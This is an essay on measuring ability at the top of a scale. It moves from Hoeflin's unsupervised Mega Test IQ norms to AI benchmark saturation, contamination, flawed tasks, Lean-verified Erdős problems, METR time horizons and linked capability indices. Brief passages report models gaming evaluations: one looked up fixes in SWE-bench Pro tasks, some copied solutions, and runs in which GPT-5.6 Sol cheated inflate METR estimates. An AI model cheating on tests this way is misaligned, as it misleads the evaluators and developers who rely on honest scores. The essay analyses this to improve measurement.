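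A deeper problem is that matching two sets of scores uses the average and spread of each set but ignores which person got which score. Hoeflin could have converted his readers' shoe sizes into IQs in the same way. The matching makes sense only if the Mega Test measures much the same thing as the earlier tests, and the evidence for that is weak. Redvaldsen, citing a 1991 review by the psychologist Roger Carlson, gives correlations of 0.14 with the Wechsler adult scale, 0.37 with the Stanford-Binet, and about 0.56 with the Cattell and an Army test. Langdon, in *Reply to Rick Rosner on Comparative Statistics for the LAIT and the Mega Test*, found a correlation of 0.36 across 98 pairs of scores.

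These correlations would probably be higher in a group with a wider range of ability, and some come from very few people. Redvaldsen's data, for example, include only 25 Wechsler scores. But the correlations are low enough to matter. Hoeflin's first table converts 45 correct answers into an IQ of about 180. With a correlation of 0.36, the best guess at the score of someone with that result on an earlier test is about 155.

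Many readers also came to the Mega Test through clubs that had admitted them for a high score on another test. Luck had raised some of those scores, so the group's earlier average overstated its ability. Scaling the Mega Test to match that average therefore inflates Mega Test scores too. Langdon noticed this in people who had taken his own test, the Langdon Adult Intelligence Test (LAIT). They averaged 155 on the LAIT and 150 on the Mega Test.

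The earlier tests have ceilings too, so few of them could measure ability at the top of the scale. Hoeflin noted that most had dropped out of his calculation at 4.5 standard deviations, leaving mainly the LAIT. But the LAIT was another unsupervised test from *Omni*, and its norms depended on the same kind of reported scores. Any error in those norms carried over to the Mega Test.

The SAT couldn't measure ability in this range. When a man applied to join the Mega Society with an SAT score of 1593 out of 1600, *Brian Schwartz' Application for Mega Membership* replied that only six people a year scored 1590 or more, too few to establish what such a score meant. By that standard, the meaning of the Mega Test's top scores is even less certain, since only two of the 3,920 people in Langdon's count scored 46 or more.

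### Persistence, second attempts and shared answers

An untimed score depends partly on how long a person is willing to work. Christopher Langan, who took the test under the name Eric Hart, scored 42 the first time and 47 the second. He told Miyaguchi that he had been trying to reach the Mega Society's original cut-off of 42 with as little effort as possible. On Hoeflin's fourth table, the two scores correspond to rarities of 1 in 225,000 and 1 in 3 million. Another reader wrote to Hoeflin that he too had done "just enough" and was disappointed that the standard had changed.

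Practice with puzzles probably helps as well. Hoeflin's next test, the Titan Test (1990), has five questions about ants crawling along the edges of five different solids, and someone who solves one has a good start on the other four. Redvaldsen accepts that such tests may not separate skill at puzzles from general ability, and that without a time limit they reward persistence and interest in the subject.

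Defenders of the tests reply that hard thinking takes time. The Mega Society argues that timed, supervised tests can't measure ability at its level, because the Stanford-Binet stops at 160. It admits that people disagree about whether the untimed tests measure the same thing. Redvaldsen adds that allowing reference books removes one way of cheating, and that using them well probably takes intelligence.

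Neither reply addresses answer sharing. The Mega Society stopped accepting the LAIT and later the Mega Test because answers had leaked, and it no longer counts Mega scores from after 1994. In late 1999 people discussed the Mega Test so openly on public forums that Miyaguchi took it off his website. Chris Cole, a member of the society, then wrote that half the answers to the Titan Test were easy to find online. In *A Letter from Glen Wooten*, Wooten suspected this was exaggerated but pointed out that nobody could enforce the Titan's ban on computers either. The society retired the Titan in 2020.

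The society now accepts two other tests by Hoeflin, the Ultra and the Power Test. According to Miyaguchi, the Power Test consists of the best problems from the Mega, Titan and Ultra tests, without the analogies and number series. It therefore still relies partly on questions from two tests that the society has retired.

### Reviews by outsiders and by the clubs

Carlson found Hoeflin's approach inventive and internally consistent, but accused him of "overinterpreting the weak data of a self-selected sample". Carlson wanted people to take the test under controlled conditions, but Hoeflin had no large group he could test that way.

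Redvaldsen was more favourable. He thought that Hoeflin's latest IQs were too high by about five points for 20 right answers and 11 points for 40, but that the Mega Test did reach the one-in-a-million level. He placed that level somewhere from 46 to 48 right answers, but no reader in his data scored above 45, which weakens the claim. He also concluded that psychologists can't use the test in its present form.

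The most favourable verdict came from the Prometheus Society, a club for people at the one-in-30,000 level. The Mega Society reports that a committee of ten Prometheus members, four of them psychologists, studied the available tests in 1998 and 1999 and found that the LAIT, the Mega and the Titan could distinguish people at one in a million. An encyclopedia entry, *Prometheus Society*, describes the committee's task more modestly, as finding tests that worked at one in 30,000. The club had an interest in the result because it already used these tests. According to *How to Become a Member*, it now accepts 36 correct answers on the Mega Test only if the test was taken before 25 April 1999, and it accepts no test that is still available.

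Some of the strongest doubts came from inside the Mega Society. One of its editorials warned of very large uncertainties above about 4.5 standard deviations, the one-in-300,000 level. Langdon thought it was "stretching things considerably" to call either his own test or Hoeflin's accurate within a couple of points of the ceiling. He proposed lowering the society's standard to one in 300,000.

### Marilyn vos Savant's IQs

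The magazine columnist Marilyn vos Savant got 46 right on her first attempt at the Mega Test. Her IQ for those answers depends on the conversion table:

| Norms | IQ for 46 right |
|---|---|
| Hoeflin's third norming | 187 |
| Hoeflin's sixth norming | 186 |
| Hoeflin's first norming | 181 |
| Hoeflin's fourth norming | about 178 |
| Langdon's norming | about 176 |
| Redvaldsen's norming | 170 or more |

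On a normal curve, a score of 187 occurs in about 1 person in 37 million and a score of 170 in about 1 in 165,000, so 170 is more than 200 times as common.

Her best-known IQ, 228, is higher still. The *Guinness Book of World Records* listed it in the 1980s, and it was reportedly a ratio IQ from a Stanford-Binet test she took at about ten. At exactly ten, that score means a mental age of about 22 years 10 months. As a deviation IQ, it would be eight standard deviations above average, or about 1 in 1.6 quadrillion, which can't be right for anyone. Guinness dropped the category in 1990 because it considered such scores too unreliable. All of these figures are compatible with vos Savant being extremely able, but they don't show how many people are as able as she is.

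### Ranking the people who took the test

The Mega Test is better at ranking its own takers. Redvaldsen reprints the scores of 83 people who took both the Mega and the Titan, and the two sets of scores correlate at about 0.86, much higher than Carlson's or Langdon's correlations with other tests. The Mega and the Titan clearly measure something in common, though it may be a mixture of reasoning, persistence and a taste for puzzles.

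Individual results can still differ widely. Four people scored 39 on the Titan Test, and their Mega scores were 40, 39, 30 and 21. On Hoeflin's fourth table, those Mega scores correspond to values from 168 down to 146. People also chose whether to take a second test and report the result, so the 83 who did may have more consistent scores than the rest would.

More elaborate statistics can improve the ranking without establishing how rare the scores are. Grady Towers, a member of the high-IQ clubs, applied the Rasch model to Hoeflin's tests. But estimating how many people lie above any point on the model's scale requires a sample of the general population. Hindemburg Melão Junior, another test writer, claims that his own method can locate the one-in-3-million level with only 3,000 people, by estimating the higher scores from the lower ones. His example requires an unselected sample, and *Omni*'s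 readers were not one. Even with such a sample, the method would assume that the pattern among ordinary scores continues far above the best person tested.

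## AI benchmarks at their ceiling and the harder tests that replace them

Hardly anyone came near full marks on Hoeflin's Mega Test. AI benchmarks are often just as hard for models at first, but within a year or two the best models may answer nearly every question correctly. The benchmark is then saturated, meaning its scores no longer separate the best systems.

### Measuring saturation

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 commonly used text benchmarks and found high or very high saturation in 29 of them.

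Their index is e^(−r²), where r is the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores divided by the gap's expected error. The index is 1 if the top five models are tied, 0.37 if the gap equals its expected error, and 0.02 if the gap is twice its expected error. An index of 0.7 or more counts as high saturation.

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, the best model scores 92 per cent and the fifth-best 90 per cent. The usual formula for the error of a percentage gives an error of 1.3 points for the gap, so the gap is 1.6 times its error and the index is 0.09, which is low. Akhtar and colleagues changed the formula to divide by the square root of the number of questions instead of the number itself. Their benchmarks ranged from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and they didn't want the largest ones to look unsaturated just because of their size. Their version gives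 an error of 7.2 points and an index of 0.93, which is very high.

The count of 29 depends heavily on the choice of formula. When the researchers recalculated the index with the usual formula, the benchmarks kept nearly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18 per cent stayed in the same category out of five. The study is good evidence about which benchmarks are more saturated than others, but much weaker evidence about how many are saturated. Its error estimates are probably too large for another reason as well. The formula treats two models as if they had answered different questions, but they answer the same questions and tend to miss the same ones, so some of the chance variation cancels out when they are compared.

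Top models can also be tied well below the maximum score. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation, and reserve saturation for benchmarks where the tied models are also near the maximum. In slides about the study, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) give the example of the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-1, whose stagnation ended when a new kind of model arrived. Unlike a saturated benchmark, a stagnant one may become useful again.

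The index can't capture this distinction because it defines the ceiling as the best score so far, which always puts the best model at the ceiling. Some of the 29 benchmarks may be stagnant.

### Safeguards that didn't help

Test writers often hope that keeping questions private will make a benchmark useful for longer. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, but only four of their 60 benchmarks were private. Even if private benchmarks saturated at half the rate of public ones, two or more of the four would still be saturated about a quarter of the time, so the study can't rule out a benefit.

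The comparison of answer formats is stronger because the two groups were similar in age. The 28 benchmarks with fixed choices and the 31 with free answers were about equally saturated. Multilingual benchmarks looked less saturated than English ones, but they were 16 months younger on average. Citations were no longer related to saturation once the researchers took age into account.

A benchmark's age and number of questions were most consistently related to saturation. The effect of age was modest. About 43 per cent of benchmarks under two years old were saturated, compared with 55 per cent of those over five, and the difference was not statistically significant. The effect of size arises partly because the number of questions is part of the index. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of comparable age, though the groups differed in age overall.

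Akhtar and colleagues recommend larger test sets, harder examples and regular updates. Harder examples are the most useful of these for measuring the strongest models, just as 40 hard questions can measure an able person as well as hundreds of easy ones. Saturation is not a problem when models have really mastered the task, as adults have mastered the names of the letters.

### FrontierMath Tier 4 in fourteen months

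FrontierMath is a set of unpublished mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. In *FrontierMath*, Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) announced hundreds of original problems by expert mathematicians. Tier 4, the hardest part, followed in July 2025.

| Model | Tier 4 score | Version |
|---|---|---|
| Best model in July 2025 | about 5% | original |
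| GPT-5 Pro | 13% | original |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | original |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 97.6% | corrected |

At first nearly every model scored close to zero, so the test could hardly rank them. Such low scores are also unstable. On Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 problems in each of two runs, but only four were the same both times.

Tier 4 was most useful when scores fell in the middle of its range. By September 2026 the top score was close to the maximum. OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra rounded the model's score to 98 per cent and described the test as saturated. By comparison, the SAT served the talent searches for about fifty years.

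The first and last scores in the table aren't strictly comparable. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records faults found in two problems in January 2026, including one in the program that graded the answers. In June, Epoch replaced the set with a corrected one of 43 problems, after addressing errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. The original scores were probably too low, but the corrections can't explain most of the rise from 5 to 97.6 per cent.

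Leaked answers are another possible explanation. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* explains that OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has 28 of the 48 original Tier 4 problems with their solutions, while Epoch keeps the other 20. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25 per cent of the problems OpenAI had and 55 per cent of the others. If OpenAI had trained the model on the answers, it should have done better on the problems OpenAI had.

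### Where Humanity's Last Exam is precise

Humanity's Last Exam is broader than FrontierMath. Nearly 1,000 specialists wrote its 2,500 questions, of which 41 per cent are in mathematics and the rest in subjects from chemistry to linguistics. The organisers kept only questions that the language models of the time couldn't reliably answer.

This filter made the exam hard, but it also raised the share of flawed questions. Suppose 5 per cent of 1,000 submitted questions have a wrong answer in the key, and the models can solve 80 per cent of the sound ones. The filter removes 760 of the 950 sound questions but hardly any of the 50 flawed ones, because the key marks correct answers to those as wrong. Flawed questions then make up about 21 per cent of the exam.

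Sharma, Nadela and Matteson, in *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, gave 37 models the 513 multiple-choice questions without images from Humanity's Last Exam. They excluded models with too many missing answers, which left 29. They found 85 questions that no model solved, so those questions couldn't help rank the models.

They fitted an item response model to the other 428. It is like the Rasch model, except that each question also has a discrimination, a number for how sharply it separates stronger from weaker models. The test was most precise at an ability of −0.35, within the range where most models were. Precision dropped substantially above 0, where the strongest models were.

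This is partly because the hardest questions tended to separate the models poorly. At its most informative point, a typical engineering question gave about a twelfth as much information as a typical computer science question did at its own. Engineering questions gave most of their information about the strongest models, but they make up only 4 per cent of the exam.

So a test can lose precision at the top even when its best performers are far from full marks. The study's estimate of where this happens is rather shaky, though, because it had only 29 answers from which to estimate each question's difficulty and discrimination. The average score on the 428 questions was 17 per cent, about what random guessing would give with six choices, and the statistical model did not account for guessing. About three-quarters of the full exam is short-answer questions, which may give different results.

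Developers seem to be moving on to other tests. Thezvi's blog post *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* lists nine benchmarks from OpenAI's charts for GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, and neither FrontierMath nor Humanity's Last Exam is among them. Companies choose charts that flatter their models, so this is only weak evidence that the exam is saturated.

### Stricter marking of easy questions

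In the same month, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind proposed a way to make easy questions more informative. For *Humanity's First Exam*, they wrote 544 simple prompts in families of four, such as a request to count the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The best five models got 96 to 98 per cent right on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues gave credit only if a model succeeded every time, the five averaged 85.8 per cent, ranging from 80.5 to 92.4.

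Scoring models on whether they succeed several times in a row spreads their scores out, and much of this wider spread is arithmetic. If mistakes are independent, a model that is right 96 per cent of the time succeeds four times in a row 85 per cent of the time, and one that is right 98 per cent of the time does so 92 per cent of the time. The gap grows from two points to seven, and the chance error in the gap grows too. Repeated tries do add information, and the stricter score is closer to what a user needs from a system that has to work every time, but it can't show which of two models would solve a harder problem.

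### A score above the error ceiling

An error ceiling is a limit below full marks caused by flawed questions. If the answer key is wrong for 30 of 100 questions, even someone who knows everything scores 70.

The clearest recent case is SWE-bench Pro, a programming test whose tasks come from the history of real software projects. The model gets a description of a change and has to write code that passes tests it doesn't see. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, an older benchmark whose tasks had leaked into training data. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation five months later.

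OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit behind that decision. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents then examined the flagged tasks and a researcher made the final judgment, finding 200 broken. In a separate review, five experienced engineers examined each task and found 249 broken. Overall, OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of the tasks were broken.

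If no model could pass a broken task, the highest possible score would be about 70 per cent, but the best models' scores had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months.

Both figures can be right because some broken tasks can still be solved. OpenAI found four kinds of flaw: tests that demanded details the description never mentioned, descriptions that left out requirements, misleading descriptions, and tests so lax that an incomplete solution could pass. The first three mostly lower scores, and the fourth raises them.

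A score of 80.3 per cent means 587 tasks passed. We can work out how many broken tasks must be among them even if the model passed every sound one:

| | Agents' review | Engineers' review |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 200 | 249 |
| Sound tasks | 531 | 482 |
| Broken tasks passed, at least | 56 | 105 |
| Broken tasks with lax tests | 30 | 69 |
| Other broken tasks passed, at least | 26 | 36 |

Lax tests explain only part of the excess. The model must also have passed at least 26 to 36 tasks that had some other flaw, and more if it failed any sound tasks.

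A model could pass a flawed task by guessing well or by finding the answer. If a test requires a particular name for a piece of code, a model that knows the project's naming habits may choose the same one. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' records. According to Hyrax (2026), a company blog, the software firm Cursor found that Claude Opus 4.8 Max had looked up the fix in 63 per cent of its successful solutions. When Cursor blocked access to the records and restricted the internet, the model's score fell from 87.1 to 73.0 per cent. A model that solved every task the audit found sound, and no others, would score 66 to 73 per cent.

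The true share of impossible tasks may also be lower than 30 per cent. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a separate audit of the whole set that found 15 to 24 per cent of the tasks unsolvable, which would put the ceiling between 76 and 85 per cent. OpenAI's reviewers, however, looked only at the 286 tasks that the filter had flagged. The filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, so it was probably better at finding tasks that reject good code than tasks that accept bad code.

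Faulty tasks can decide how models rank when their scores approach the highest score possible without cheating. Suppose 30 per cent of a benchmark's tasks are impossible to solve without knowing the expected answer, and two models solve 95 and 99 per cent of the rest. They score 66.5 and 69.3 per cent overall. If the weaker model has also memorised the answers to a tenth of the impossible tasks, it gains three points and overtakes the stronger one with 69.5 per cent.

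### From school tests to unsolved problems

Replacing a saturated benchmark with a harder one is much like out-of-level testing. In mathematics, the early replacements also came from school maths. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* describes a set of grade-school problems from about 2021, on which children aged nine to 12 scored 60 per cent and OpenAI's model scored 55. By 2023 OpenAI's best model could solve those problems easily, and it scored 700 out of 800 on the maths section of the SAT.

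SMPY's cut-off for the top 1 in 10,000 was also 700, but the model's score means something different. The seventh-graders had to solve the problems by reasoning, without having learned the algebra, whereas a language model has read a great deal of algebra and probably many SAT questions.

The SAT worked for the talent searches because it was already in use with an older group. Adults who knew the answers had written the questions, and the results of thousands of 17-year-olds showed that people could solve the questions and gave each score a meaning. For a few more levels of difficulty, benchmark writers could also use questions meant for older groups. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, which introduces a set of open problems, reports that high school mathematics still challenged AI systems in mid-2024, and that by the end of 2025 they were solving problems meant only for top experts.

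FrontierMath has only part of what out-of-level testing uses. Experts could write its problems and supply the answers, but the score is a percentage of problems solved, and there is no norm group of mathematicians to compare it with. No group is more advanced than the experts, so the next step was to use problems that nobody had solved.

Unsolved problems are especially useful as test questions because the test writer doesn't need to know the answers. But their difficulty is also unknown. A problem may be open because generations of mathematicians have failed to solve it or because hardly anyone has tried.

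### Checking an answer nobody knows

One solution is to use problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. For example, if a problem asks for a network with certain properties, a program can test any network a model proposes. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes a collection of such open problems. Most open problems in mathematics don't fit, because they require proof of a general statement. The method can also bring back the error ceiling, since an object nobody has found may not exist. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, report that Epoch expects 10 to 40 per cent of the problems in its collection to be unsolvable.

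A benchmark that Epoch released in September 2026 requires models to prove or disprove 68 conjectures associated with Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who posed hundreds of problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists Erdős's problems, chose the ones he thought most interesting and difficult from the 652 that were still open. Because a model can answer with a disproof, the benchmark can include conjectures that turn out to be false.

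The model submits only the text of its proof, which must be written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. A separate program, Comparator, checks that the proof establishes exactly the original statement, assumes nothing beyond Lean's standard axioms, and is valid at each step. This prevents a model from, for example, changing a definition so that the conjecture becomes trivially true. Grading doesn't require anyone to know the answer beforehand or to understand the proof.

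Requiring proofs in Lean makes the task harder in a way that has little to do with finding the idea, so a model could have the right argument and still score nothing. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of an earlier Erdős problem that an OpenAI model had solved in an 18-page proof. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mostly because it relied on a result that nobody had yet written in Lean.

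### Almost everyone at zero

Each model had one attempt at each of the 68 conjectures, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two, or 3 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

This is a floor effect, the reverse of a ceiling effect. A zero sets no lower limit on ability, just as a perfect score sets no upper limit. The four models at zero may differ greatly, but the test can't rank them. Their scores do show that they have little chance of solving problems like these. If a model had the same chance on every problem, a score of zero out of 68 would make a chance above about 4 per cent unlikely.

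Under the same assumption, a model exactly as good as GPT-6 Astra would score zero about 13 per cent of the time. Epoch's further attempts show that the difference was not luck. GPT-6 Astra solved one of its two problems on all six attempts and the other on all four.

The further attempts, some with larger budgets, brought the total to five problems solved, at a cost of more than $220,000. One of the extra three was Erdős's first serious problem, from 1931. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two groups of members have the same sum, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. Erdős thought the largest number in a set of n members could never be smaller than some fixed fraction of 2^n. GPT-6 Astra disproved this by showing that the largest number can be an arbitrarily small fraction of 2^n. It had already found a disproof in the main run, but that one didn't count because it cost $405. A near-zero score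 can therefore depend as much on the budget as on the model.

The saturation index is misleading for a test this hard. The highest score is 3 per cent and the fifth-highest is 0, and the gap between them is only half the error calculated with Akhtar and colleagues' formula. The resulting index of 0.78 would count as high saturation, even though the best model failed 66 of 68 problems.

In the same month, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on Tier 4 and 3 per cent on the Erdős set. On the Rasch scale, the two sets would be about seven units apart in difficulty, and a test for this model should be between them. The First Proof project, run by mathematicians, comes closer to that range. It uses problems from research that already have short proofs, which the contributors haven't published. First Proof (2026) reports the results of the project's October round, in which GPT-6 Astra solved seven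 of ten problems and a larger system using the same model solved nine. Ten problems are far too few for precise scores. Every problem was solved by at least one system, so the next round will need harder ones.

### Questions that wear out

A language model may have read nearly every public page where someone posted a benchmark's answers, whereas a 12-year-old who took the SAT might have practised on a few old questions. The model's developer can also use the same training data for every later model. The Mega Society had to retire its tests when answers leaked, and benchmark makers have to expect a leak from the day they publish.

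An open problem has no solution to leak until someone solves it, but solutions are soon published. By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), according to the benchmark's web page. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs earlier that month.

The five models that Epoch tested first can't have learned these solutions, because their training data end earlier. For later models, Epoch proposes leaving out any problem solved before a model's training data end and comparing all models on the rest. This is fair, but it makes the floor effect worse. No model had solved any of the 51 remaining conjectures by the end of October, so every earlier model scores zero on them, and GPT-6 Astra's score would fall from 3 per cent to 0. Solving one of the 51 would show that a new model is better than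 the old ones, but the comparison couldn't rank the old ones against each other.

Partial contamination is harder to deal with. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that a proof of an open problem may recombine methods from the literature, and that experts can take some time to judge how much of it is new. Human mathematicians also build on what they have read, so this kind of contamination is a less serious problem than a leaked answer key.

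### Who can write and mark the questions?

Esposito (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, argues that the hardest questions do the most to distinguish the best models from one another, and that only a few people can write them. Using data on more than a thousand professionals from the company micro1, Esposito documents a pay premium for expert judgment that is hard to reduce to rules. Wechsler and the College Board never faced this shortage of question writers, because many adults can write questions for a bright 12-year-old or a 17-year-old.

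Using open problems reduces the need for people to write test questions, though someone still has to choose good problems. Bloom admits that his selection reflects his own taste. Seven of the 68 problems are about one kind of set, so a single new idea might solve several at once.

Markers can be even scarcer. First Proof brought thirty expert reviewers together for two days in October to grade five AI systems' solutions to ten problems, each with a known proof of no more than 12 pages. That took 60 person-days for at most 50 solutions, and reviewers have to repeat the work for every new system.

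OpenAI's October release shows that AI can produce solutions faster than people can review them. thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI* reports that an unreleased model attempted about 4,000 problems and produced 722 manuscripts, using an average of three hours' computing for each solution found. At First Proof's pace, the same thirty reviewers would need about six weeks of full-time work to check them, and much longer if the manuscripts are harder to follow. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts that had no Lean proofs. Many of the manuscripts have Lean proofs, but ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) notes that outside experts haven't reviewed all of the work.

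A computer check settles whether a proof is valid, but only for the statement in the code. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* describes a study of OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which govern the flow of fluids. Anders Hansen of Cambridge University and his colleagues found that the Lean code did not match the written paper. Hansen thinks the code contains a correct solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. In late October the company announced a 1,147-page proof of part of another famous problem, but it is withholding the proof while five physicists decide whether they believe it.

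For the Erdős set, people mainly have to check that each Lean statement matches the original conjecture. This is far less work than reading proofs, and they only do it once, though it still takes someone who understands both the mathematics and the code. AI wrote 18 of the 68 statements and Bloom reviewed them, but Epoch warned at the launch that its own staff were not Lean experts and that errors might remain.

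## Scales for AI performance that run past the human range

GPT-6 Astra's scores on FrontierMath don't show how much better it is than a model from 2023, because each benchmark has its own questions and its own maximum. To follow AI systems over many years, researchers need a scale that extends past the hardest questions on any one benchmark. The three best-known scales have no fixed top score. One rates a model by how long people need for the tasks it can complete, another by its combined results on many benchmarks, and the third by its results against opponents.

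### Difficulty in hours of human work

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model by its time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the time a human expert would need for tasks that the model is expected to complete at a given success rate, usually 50 or 80 per cent.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon measure. For that paper, METR timed people with relevant expertise on two existing sets of tasks and on 66 new, shorter ones. These software and research tasks took people between one second and 16 hours, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). Each model tries each task about eight times, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, and METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time.

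The curve has the same form as the Rasch model's. The logarithm of the human time is the task's difficulty, and the logarithm of the horizon is the model's ability. METR also estimates how steeply each model's success falls as tasks get longer. If the slope is 1 and the logarithms are natural ones, the formula simplifies to

chance of success = h / (h + t),

where h is the 50 per cent horizon and t is the time the task takes a person. A model with a horizon of 16 hours would then have a 94 per cent chance on a one-hour task, 80 per cent on a four-hour task and 20 per cent on a 64-hour task. Its 80 per cent horizon would be four hours.

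### Five tasks of 16 hours or more

Only five of the 228 tasks in METR's suite take people 16 hours or longer, so the suite has an item ceiling even though the scale has no upper limit. Suppose two models, with horizons of 20 and 80 hours, each try five 20-hour tasks once. On average the weaker model solves 2.5 and the stronger one solves four, but about one time in four the weaker model does at least as well. Running each task eight times helps less than it might seem, because a model that solves a task once can often solve it again.

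In March 2026, Cotra of METR wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR's task suite was nearly saturated. She gave a time horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 per cent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. She added that for most of the long tasks, METR had guessed how long humans would take instead of measuring it. METR calls results above 16 hours unreliable with these tasks.

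Cheating causes even more trouble at this level. In June 2026 METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3, 71 or over 270 hours, depending on how it counted runs in which the model cheated. Suppose, for example, that a model makes 40 attempts at 20-hour tasks, passes 16 without cheating, passes 16 by cheating and fails eight. Its success rate is 40 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 67 per cent if METR drops those runs, and 80 per cent if they count as passes. The formula above then gives horizons of 13, 40 and 80 hours respectively.

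Doing better on easy tasks can also shorten a model's horizon, potentially by hours. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6's horizon would have fallen by about a quarter if it had passed all the short tasks it failed. The extra passes make the fitted curve steeper, so it drops to 50 per cent at a shorter task length.

### How long does a task take a person?

METR treats the average time of the people who finished a task as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a LessWrong post, also includes the people who gave up. Someone who stops after ten hours has shown that the task would have taken them longer than that. Counting these failed attempts raised the time horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people's times would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

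The growth rate was much steadier. The doubling time for horizons changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, because an error that makes all human times too short by the same factor shifts every model's horizon by that factor. The trend could still be distorted if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, because those tasks would look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more of METR's data.

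METR has since written harder tasks. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) noted that most of the original tasks had taken people eight hours or less. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Citing the news site The Information, Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) puts GPT-6 Astra's horizon at about a working week and the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

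At that rate, time horizons would grow from one week of work to four in about seven months. METR would then need month-long tasks to measure them, and having three people attempt each of ten such tasks would take 30 person-months.

### Linking fifty benchmarks into one score

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts models and benchmarks on one scale without using human completion times. Epoch AI assumes that each model has a single capability level and each benchmark a single difficulty level, and that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between them, again following the Rasch curve. Each benchmark also has its own discrimination, which is how steeply scores rise with capability. By Lewis's count, the index combines about 50 benchmarks and 200 models, and most models have results on only a minority of the benchmarks.

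Suppose model A scores 88 per cent on an easy benchmark and model B scores 98 per cent. On the curve, 88 per cent is about two units above the benchmark's difficulty and 98 per cent is about four, so B is about two units ahead of A. On a harder benchmark, B scores 27 per cent and model C scores 73 per cent, which puts C about two units ahead of B. C is therefore about four units ahead of A, even though they have no benchmark in common. The calculation predicts A would score only about 5 per cent on the harder benchmark.

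The whole comparison depends on model B, which scores near the easy benchmark's maximum. If B had scored 99 per cent instead of 98, its lead over A and C's lead over A would each be 0.7 units larger. A handful of faulty questions or leaked answers could produce a difference of that size. Epoch can extend the index upwards by adding harder benchmarks, but an error in one link carries over to every model above it. The three-model example doesn't show that these errors partly cancel out when many benchmarks overlap.

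The index has no natural zero or unit. Epoch first gave GPT-5 a score of 2.7 and later rescaled the same result to 150.

Developers also calculate their own versions of the index. OpenAI's has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with 14 points a year in Epoch's estimate since late 2024, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). METR examined Anthropic's version for a report summarised in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). The scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may overstate the real improvement, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). It also warned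 that growth may have been unusually slow in the earlier period.

### Elo ratings and the gap between engines and people

Chess players have long used ratings that come only from results against one another. In the system named after the physicist Arpad Elo, a player's expected score in a game, where a win counts 1 and a draw 0.5, is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap / 400)),

where the gap is the player's rating minus the opponent's. A player 400 points ahead has an expected score of 10/11, or 0.91. The formula is the Rasch formula in different units, with an opponent in place of a question. Chatbot leaderboards apply the same idea to people's votes on which of two answers they prefer.

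The best human chess players are rated a little under 2,900, while the lists that rank chess programs put the strongest well above 3,500. At a gap of 700 points, the human should score about 1.7 points in 100 games. If a grandmaster drew two games of such a match and lost the rest, the rating formula would put the gap at about 800 points. With one draw it would give about 920, and with none it would give no finite estimate. A single game could therefore change the estimated gap by more than 100 points.

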